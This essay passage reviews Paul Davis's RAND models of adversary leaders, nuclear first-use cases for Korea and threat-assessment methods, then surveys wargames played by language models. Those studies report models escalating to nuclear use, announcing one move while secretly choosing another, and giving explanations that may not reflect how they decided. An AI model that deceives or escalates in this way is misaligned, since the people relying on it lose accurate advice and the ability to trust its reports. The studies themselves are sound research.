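Davis applied his approach to nuclear weapons early on. In *Modeling Decisionmaking of Potential Proliferators as Part of Developing Counterproliferation Strategies*, Arquilla and Davis (1993) used the same likely, best and worst cases for leaders deciding whether to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Soon afterward Davis and Zalmay Khalilzad, a RAND colleague, assessed strategies for negotiating with North Korea under its new ruler, Kim Jong Il. Davis recalled that officials found the analysis interesting and provocative but "not, regrettably, persuasive enough".

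He returned to the subject of Korea in a 2016 paper on deterrence and stability, in which he and several colleagues wrote that America's promise to protect South Korea with nuclear weapons depends on who is president and on the politics of the moment. The same year he ran a human war game in Seoul about a nuclear crisis, and in 2017 he used it to illustrate what he calls the model-game-model approach. Analysts start with a model, use it to design a game, and then correct and enlarge the model using what the players do and say. The players' job is to find moves that the modelers missed, which Davis had long thought was the job people did best.

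A game can show that a model has left something out. It is weaker evidence about what the real leader would do, because the players are guessing too. Davis and Bennett describe a troubling example, the 1983 American game Proud Prophet. In the game, NATO used a few nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion, the Red team responded massively, and half a billion people died in the war that followed. Davis and Bennett take this as a warning about what existing war plans can lead to, though they acknowledge in a footnote that some people would blame a Red team that followed Soviet doctrine too closely.

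### Ten ways to start a nuclear war

Their 2021 paper describes ten hypothetical cases in which North Korea or the United States uses nuclear weapons first. Davis and Bennett looked for cases in two ways. They first classified how a nuclear war could start: through a peacetime mistake, through a conflict that escalates out of control, or on purpose. Past incidents illustrate the first two. In June 1980, the American warning system reported a Soviet attack, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to call the president when he learned it was a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis, the officers of a Soviet submarine argued over whether to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

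Davis and Bennett's other method was to ask how a leader could talk himself into using the weapon. They drew a diagram with four questions: whether he has a motive, whether using the weapon seems legitimate, whether it could succeed, and whether the consequences are bearable. A North Korean leader might believe that his regime is about to fall and that this makes any defense legitimate. He might have heard that the Americans would go home after losing about 20,000 people, a belief that some North Korean escapees attribute to the leadership. He might then persuade himself that the war would stay small. Davis and Bennett put the motive first because people often start with a wish to act and then underestimate the consequences.

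| First user | Circumstances | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Conditions as in 2021 | Get attention and concessions with a harmless demonstration |
| North Korea | Many US troops have left during a thaw that then turned sour | Make South Korea expel the rest and declare its friendship |
| North Korea | South Korea is building nuclear weapons and the US is distracted | Win quickly |
| North Korea | War looks imminent | Restore deterrence with high-altitude bursts that damage electronics |
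| North Korea | An attack on its leaders looks imminent | Restore deterrence with limited strikes |
| North Korea | An attack on its leaders looks imminent | Use the weapons before losing them |
| North Korea | Kim is about to lose a war and his life | Die gloriously and destroy the enemy |
| United States | North Korea is about to attack Seoul and American cities with weapons of mass destruction | Kill the leadership and limit the damage |
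| United States | North Korea has used chemical or biological weapons in Korea | Respond decisively |
| United States | A surprise attack has devastated US forces in the region | Destroy North Korea's leadership and nuclear weapons |

The cases also show how each side's fears could increase the other's. North Korea strikes in two of them because it expects an attack on its leaders, and in another the United States attacks those leaders because it expects North Korea to strike. But all ten cases are deliberate decisions. The tables include no separate case for the false alarms and accidents that Davis and Bennett describe vividly, or for their warning that AI and the demand for speed may favor escalation.

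Davis and Bennett do not estimate how likely each case is, which they call "a dubious activity". Experts have a poor record of predicting disasters. They write that as late as 2010, American experts had no sense that Russia would soon seize Crimea. Few people in the mid-1990s would have thought a US invasion of Iraq in 2003 plausible. Davis and Bennett would use the cases to identify and avoid dangerous circumstances. *Influencing Adversary States*, a RAND study from the same year, addressed the same problem for a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan.

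They reasonably refuse to put numbers on likelihoods, but they can't avoid judging them. They call some cases far more plausible than others, judge an unprovoked North Korean invasion implausible for the foreseeable future, and suggest that a country already losing a war is perhaps more likely to use nuclear weapons first. Officials have to make similar judgments when a measure helps in one case and hurts in another. For example, threatening Kim's life might deter an invasion, but it might also cause the two cases that begin with his fear of being killed.

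### What could prove a leader model wrong

In 2003 Davis proposed two questions for judging such models. Does the model have a reasonable logical form? Do the values that analysts try cover what is known and unknown? His example was whether a leader like Saddam would escalate, given his values, his prospects, his state of mind and his capability. Adding up four scores would be a mistake, because a leader without the weapons cannot use them however much he wants to. Capability has to multiply the rest:

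chance of escalation = capability × (a × values + b × prospects + c × state of mind)

Here a, b and c are weights. In the table that Davis used to check the formula, the chance is 75 percent when all four factors favor escalation, 10 percent when only capability does, and zero without capability. The printed table also lists one combination twice, with chances of 50 and 25 percent, presumably because of a misprint. A reader can spot this inconsistency quickly, which supports Davis's case for small tables.

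Davis's two questions can expose bad logic, but neither involves comparing the model with what a leader did. Even that comparison can be uninformative. For example, Saddam used no weapons of mass destruction in 2003, but Iraq turned out to have no stockpile. The table is consistent with this outcome whatever his values or state of mind, so the war did not test the table's assumptions about them.

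In *Extended Deterrence, Compellence and the "Old World Order"*, Arquilla and Davis (1992) applied their two types to Colombia's attempts to retake Panama in 1903–04, Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935, North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 and China's blockade of the island of Quemoy in 1958. They found that Britain had mistaken Mussolini, a conqueror, for an incrementalist. President Marroquín of Colombia was an incrementalist, but his country was bankrupt. He sent troops by sea twice and then overland through the jungle, where malaria and yellow fever turned them back.

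These four cases provide weak support for prospect theory. Mussolini, Kim Il Sung and Mao were all doing well enough that the theory predicted caution, yet all three used force. Arquilla and Davis replied that conquerors are less sensitive to the effects the theory describes, and that powerful sponsors and control over the timing also encouraged these leaders. They may be right, but if both desperate incrementalists and contented conquerors attack, the two types can explain almost any attack after the event. Arquilla and Davis also chose only cases in which deterrence had failed, so they could not check whether the same conditions were present when it worked.

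Rational-actor theorists, who explain decisions by a leader's goals and his beliefs about the odds, would ask why the models need two personalities. If Saddam thought the Americans would not intervene, invading Kuwait could have been a sensible gamble for a fairly ordinary dictator. Davis's own illustration gives them some support, because both versions of a leader agree on the best and worst results of a full-scale invasion but differ over what will probably happen. The distinction between beliefs and goals matters for policy because a clear warning may correct a mistaken belief but do little about a craving for glory.

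Davis can answer that real leaders don't calculate odds in this way, and that deterrence fails more often than a simple rational theory suggests. He cites research by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, who found that in crises of the 19th and 20th centuries, last-minute efforts to deter an attack failed more often than they succeeded, even though the aggressor ultimately lost about two-thirds of the time. *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein* makes a similar point about weaker countries that attack stronger ones. These records are evidence against the idea that leaders judge their chances well, but they don't show whether ambition or bad information misled them.

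Regional experts might object that two types are too few to cover Bogotá, Rome, Beijing and Baghdad. RAND's *Coercing Saddam Hussein* (1998) notes that Saddam gave in to Iran over the Shatt al-Arab waterway in 1975 and accepted a no-fly zone over southern Iraq after the Gulf War. Both of Davis's models of Saddam allow him to reverse course, but an expert would want to know why he did so on those occasions. Experts on North Korea disagree with each other. Davis and Bennett quote a senior defector who says the government's main fear is collapse from within, and scholars who call such a collapse a myth. They also warn that most escapees' accounts of the leadership are second- or third-hand.

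Researchers can now test the models of Saddam against better evidence than Davis had when he built them. The FBI interviewed Saddam in 2004, and historians have studied Iraqi government records. The conqueror model would be supported by evidence that Saddam believed in an American and Kuwaiti plot before August 1990, and weakened by evidence that he invented it afterward to justify himself. If he expected a large American army to come and invaded anyway, Davis was wrong to think that Saddam had judged the risks acceptably low.

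## AI and machine learning in threat detection, social simulation and wargaming

Counterterrorism officials often have to judge whether someone is dangerous from little more than a name and a few reports of uneven quality. Davis, Perry and colleagues (2016) worked on this problem for the Office of Naval Research in *Uncertainty-sensitive heterogeneous information fusion*. Heterogeneous information fusion means combining different kinds of evidence, such as an informant's story, a travel record and an analyst's impression, into one assessment. Some of the evidence may be vague, contradictory or deliberately false. The team wanted to get better both at detecting people who pose a threat and at clearing people who have been falsely accused.

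### Combining reports about a suspect

Any method of combining the evidence depends on an assumption about what makes a person dangerous. In an invented example, analysts rate a man 8 out of 10 for motivation and 2 for capability. The average is 5, which suggests a moderate threat. Under a stricter rule that requires at least 3 on each factor before averaging, he does not count as a threat. Under this rule, as in Davis's formula for a leader such as Saddam, a lack of capability outweighs any amount of motivation.

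A drawback of the stricter rule is that the result can depend heavily on whether a single report is true. If one new report raises the man's capability from 2 to 3, the simple average rises only from 5 to 5.5, but under the stricter rule his rating jumps from no threat to 5.5.

Averaging also hides doubts about a source. Suppose a second man rates 6 for capability, and an informant says he is planning an attack. If the informant is truthful, the man's motivation is 9. If the informant is acting on a grudge, it is 1. The analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that the informant is truthful, which gives an average motivation of 3.4 and an overall rating of 4.7. That rating hides the analysts' actual view, which is that there is a 70 percent chance that the man is harmless and a 30 percent chance that he is a serious threat, with a rating of 7.5.

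Davis's team wanted analysts to record two-peaked judgments like this one. *Priority Challenges for Social and Behavioral Research and Its Modeling* (Davis, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the method. The software combined the evidence in several competing ways. One resembled Bayes's rule, which revises a probability as each report comes in. Another maximized entropy, which roughly means assuming as little as possible beyond what the evidence supports. The analysts also varied the data and the structure of the model, as in Davis's other exploratory work. The analysis could stop if the methods agreed, but otherwise the analysts might have to go back to the original reports to judge which method was more credible in that case.

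Researchers more often study automated fusion, but the team thought a senior analyst had to stay involved. In their sample assessment, a man is probably not a threat, but there is a real chance he is. The first priority is to learn about his capabilities and what he has access to. All the evidence against him comes from two correlated sources, so the analysts also need to look into his accuser.

Correlation between sources can greatly change the estimated chance that someone is a threat. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a threat, and an informant is 20 times as likely to report someone who is a threat as someone who isn't. One report raises the chance to about 2 percent. A second, independent report raises it to about 29 percent. If the second informant is only repeating the first, the chance should stay at 2 percent.

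Because terrorists are rare, even an accurate method produces mostly false alarms when an agency applies it to a large population. In a population of a million people that includes 100 real threats, a method that flags 99 percent of real threats and 1 percent of everyone else would flag 99 real threats and about 10,000 innocent people. An analyst could clear many of the innocent people, as the team intends, but only by looking further into their lives and intruding on their privacy. In their summary, Davis and colleagues explain how analysts would deal with disagreements between the methods but give no rate of false alarms or missed threats.

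RAND held a workshop on privacy and ethics in social-behavioral research in December 2016. Davis and colleagues warned afterward that some data collection could violate the intent of the law, and suggested that new laws might be needed. They also worried that officials could do serious harm by acting on insights from models.

### Theory and data in social simulation

A rule that requires some minimum of capability is a small theory of terrorism, and someone has to check it against data. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, commissioned *Priority Challenges* to help it decide how to invest in social-behavioral modeling, the modeling of how people and groups behave. The problems considered included radicalization, foreign information campaigns and the opioid epidemic. Davis and colleagues thought models were helping with such problems far less than they could. Many models existed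 only as computer code that no one but the programmer could understand. Modelers sometimes built a model first and only then, "annoyingly", asked social scientists to estimate the inputs.

Davis and colleagues wanted more emphasis on causal models, which represent what produces an effect, and less on statistical models, which may capture only what tends to accompany it. In an invented example, researchers divide a population into four groups, each scored 8 or 2 for motivation and for capability, and count attempted attacks per million people.

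| Group | Attempted attacks | Best prediction from adding the two effects |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated and capable | 64 | 55 |
| Motivated, not capable | 16 | 25 |
| Capable, not motivated | 16 | 25 |
| Neither | 4 | −5 |

If a routine statistical analysis adds the effects of motivation and capability, it underrates the most dangerous group and predicts a negative number of attacks by the least dangerous. Multiplying the two scores gives all four numbers exactly. A researcher would be unlikely to try multiplication without a theory that an attack requires both motivation and capability.

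Davis's remedy is to include a term suggested by theory in the statistical analysis along with the usual ones, an approach he and a colleague had earlier called motivated metamodeling. If the term helps explain the data, that tends to confirm the theory. If it doesn't, the researchers drop it and have the result they would have reached anyway. Davis and colleagues wanted theory-informed and data-driven work to compete routinely in this way.

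Many empirical researchers are reluctant to include more variables than their data can support. Davis and colleagues joke that an experimentalist told to consider fifteen variables might quit talking to the theorist. Their answer is multiresolution modeling. If, in the theory, the fifteen variables act mainly through three others, the experimentalist can concentrate on those three. This makes the analysis manageable, but the three may be hard to measure, as the strength of a belief is.

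The correction can also start from the data. In scenario discovery, which Davis's RAND colleagues developed, an algorithm searches the results of many model runs for combinations of inputs that lead to very different outcomes. In the halt problem, it might find that the capital falls whenever the aircraft are late and the attacker is fast, and an analyst could then ask why. Davis and colleagues found that the search's success depends partly on hints from theory about which variables to use.

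*An Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Perspective on Social Simulation* (Osoba and Davis, 2019) is a chapter in *Social-Behavioral Modeling for Complex Systems*, edited by Davis, O'Mahony and Pfautz. It describes a "theory-data gap", a mismatch between the data researchers can measure and the theories that could explain them. Phones, social media and sales records show in great detail what people do, but seldom why. The number of angry posts, for example, is easy to count but may be a poor measure of motivation. *Priority Challenges* recommends uncertain data on the right variable over precise data on a poor substitute.

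Osoba and Davis saw particular unrealized potential in two of the newer methods, adversarial training and fuzzy cognitive maps. In adversarial training, a model learns by competing with another that tries to defeat it. A fuzzy cognitive map is a diagram of causes and effects in which each link has a strength. A social scientist can draw one from theory, and a computer can calculate what follows from it.

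Davis and colleagues proposed rating such models separately on how well they describe, explain, account for past events, support exploration and coarse prediction, and predict precisely. They did not want to judge models mainly on accurate prediction, which they thought few social models would ever achieve, and they pointed out that Darwin's theory of natural selection predicted little. This is a reasonable defense of explanatory models, but it makes weak ones harder to reject, as with Davis's two types of aggressive leader.

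### Speed, misperception and the uses of AI

By 2018 Davis wanted officials to use models somewhat as pilots use flight simulators, to build intuition before they need it. Davis and colleagues observed that good senior officials have typically learned from models while remaining skeptical of their predictions, whereas mid-level managers often claim to need predictions.

A crisis may leave little time for skepticism about AI. Davis and Bennett called the use of AI inevitable, but "ominous" when people also believe they must decide extremely fast. They conceded that this belief is sometimes right, since missile defenses may have to act within minutes and cyber defenses within milliseconds. They worried that the demand for speed could bias decisions toward escalation.

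Davis and Bennett illustrated escalation with a conventional war in which the adversary launches a major cyberattack on the United States. The United States responds with wider precision strikes. The adversary then makes limited use of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and after another round the conflict becomes a general nuclear war. They noted that highly competitive players in some recent war games escalate in ways that they consider limited but the other side does not.

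In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, Davis and Bracken (2022) want AI to help human players and simulated agents understand how an adversary, working with uncertainties and false impressions, might see and calculate things. A player who understood how a move would look to the opponent might choose a different one. They are concerned with wars against countries that have weapons of mass destruction and advanced space, cyber and long-range precision weapons. They also discuss decision aids for war games, with and without AI, that draw on theory, simulation, history and earlier games.

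Davis and Bracken say that the AI should account for both the risk of a catastrophe with no winner and the possibility of an outcome with meaningful winners and losers. The two can conflict. A program that treats every nuclear war as the end of the world will not help a player understand a leader who thinks he can win a small one, as in some of the Korean cases, but the program also has to account for the danger that such a leader is wrong.

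Davis and Bracken (2025) first appeared online nine months before ChatGPT was released, and in a journal issue three years later. Its keywords include cognitive modeling and massive scenario generation. Other researchers have since put language models into war games for their own purposes. Their experiments offer some evidence on whether today's AI could do what Davis and Bracken want, though Davis and Bracken did not make this comparison.

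### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with six between each pair of models and one by each model against itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move, then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be different. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not know it was accidental.

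| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use or worse | Games with threats of strategic strikes or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

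People have often been more cautious. Davis and Bennett write that in high-level Cold War games, players resembling civilian national leaders were extremely reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose because the scenarios were different, and Proud Prophet, a game among humans, also ended in catastrophe.

The models were often good at forecasting each other's moves. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a scale where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. GPT-5.2's missed by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models were worse at identifying the reasons for a move. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, but Payne concludes from Claude's private reasoning that it was deliberate. If GPT-5.2 had been advising a human player, it would have passed on the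 kind of misperception that Davis and Bracken want AI to help people recognize.

In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won. In another, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but forecast only another threat, and all-out war followed. Payne counts this as a failure of foresight. But his account implies that GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule turned into war, so Gemini's forecast of its opponent's decision was roughly right.

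GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. It lost every game without one and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of them. With a deadline, it won 75 percent of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. In one case it described multiple nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", much like the human players Davis and Bennett describe.

These results only partly fit the warning about speed, because the deadlines in Payne's games set the turn on which a losing position became final but didn't require the models to respond faster. A leader about to lose has a reason to gamble however long he has to decide. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

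Every one of Payne's games had a winner, including those that reached all-out nuclear war. No result counted as a catastrophe for both sides, so the games covered only half of what Davis and Bracken asked for. This scoring may account for some of the models' risk-taking.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data on language models and very little on people. They think the escalation was predictable because the models learned from published writing on strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. This explanation is plausible, but they admit that any account of how models weigh such influences is very uncertain.

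Their objection is sound if an analyst wants to know what Kim Jong Un would do. It is weaker if the games are used to study Davis and Bennett's concern, because a government that consults a language model in a crisis needs to know how the model behaves.

### A language model as Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game run by George Mason University's National Security Institute, in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defense attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. In the game's scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Over five turns, the model had to weigh Russia's priorities and the influence of its institutions against a penalty for escalation, then produce one national decision. A game controller checked the model's moves only for obvious errors.

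The model played coherently and put pressure on the NATO side. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, Russia blocked it with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage portraying the inspection as aggression. The response split the allies between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument.

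The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia nevertheless found the simulated Russia too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate or emotional step. Payne's models used nuclear weapons in most of their games, so the difference shows how much behavior can depend on the model, the scenario and the instructions. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to language models' tendency to give measured, consensus-style answers. The instructions gave Putin's regime the greatest weight but left out his temperament and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

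The model also made factual mistakes. It cited a 1974 maritime convention to justify a safety zone around the platform, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

One of the specialists' biggest complaints was that ChatGPT described what each move would accomplish but not why it had rejected the alternatives. This was partly because the instructions didn't ask it to. The first Red Agent, from 1981, had a similar weakness, which RAND addressed by writing rules that people could read. Wolfe recommends requiring the model to record the alternatives it considered. Specialists could then dispute its stated reasons, but a language model's written explanation may not show how it actually reached a decision, whereas the rules in the 1980s system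 did.

Wolfe also recommends giving the model a profile of the leader, including his sensitivity to humiliation and his appetite for risk. Davis would presumably want at least two such profiles. A language model could easily play both, but it might not make them different enough. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which earlier models played a US–China crisis and failed to represent meaningful variation in their opponents' characteristics.

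Two of Davis's colleagues at RAND object to using AI as an adversary in wargames. In *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (Defense One, 2025), Stephen Worman, who directs RAND's Center for Gaming, and Bryan Rooney accept AI for running variations on a well-understood game, because analysts can check the results by other means. They consider it much riskier when the subject is poorly understood, and potentially misleading when the purpose is to learn why people make certain choices. People are good at reading other people but often misread machines, so a game against an AI may mostly teach players about dealing with AI.

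Wolfe's results partly support them. The attachés said that their inability to interpret Russia's intentions made the game less realistic, and working out an adversary's intentions is much of what officials do in a crisis. Worman and Rooney acknowledge that a human team playing Russia is also an imperfect substitute. Wolfe's game had no human Red team, so it can't show whether an AI plays Russia worse than people do.

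The critics object less to AI as an adviser. Panda and Reddie would let language models help human players think through an adversary's likely responses, which is similar to the help Davis and Bracken want for participants. Researchers could test whether this works by giving only some human teams an AI adviser, then comparing how well each team understood what its opponent believed. The opponents would have to be human and write down their beliefs as they played. Payne's games had no human players, and in Wolfe's the AI was the opponent, so neither experiment shows whether such an adviser would help.
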